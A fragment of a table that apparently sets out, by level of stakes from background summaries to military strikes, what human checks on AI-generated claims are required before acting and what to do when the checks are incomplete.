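| Use a background summary | Wasted time; easy to correct | Retrieval with quoted passages and an AI label. The reader opens the source of any claim before reusing it. | Use the summary, marked as unchecked. |
| Circulate a report | Readers repeat the error | An AI claim check. A named person opens the source of every key claim and looks at its date and origin. | Hold the report, or name the unchecked claim at the top. |
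| Warn troops of an attack | A false alarm, or deaths if the warning is late | Someone confirms that the source exists and supports the warning. | Send the warning at once as unconfirmed and keep checking. |
| Board a ship | Deaths or a clash with another state; hard to reverse | All the checks for a report, plus evidence with a separate origin. A reviewer judges the evidence before reading the draft and considers innocent explanations. | Follow the ship without boarding it. |
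| Strike a fixed site | Irreversible | All the checks for a boarding, plus target vetting, a recent image, and a search of public maps and analysts' remarks for signs of civilian use. | Take the site off the list until staff finish. |
| Strike a mobile target | Irreversible, but delay may also cost lives | Live confirmation of the target and its surroundings, against criteria set in advance. A person able to stop the attack watches throughout. | The commander decides and signs for each missing check. |
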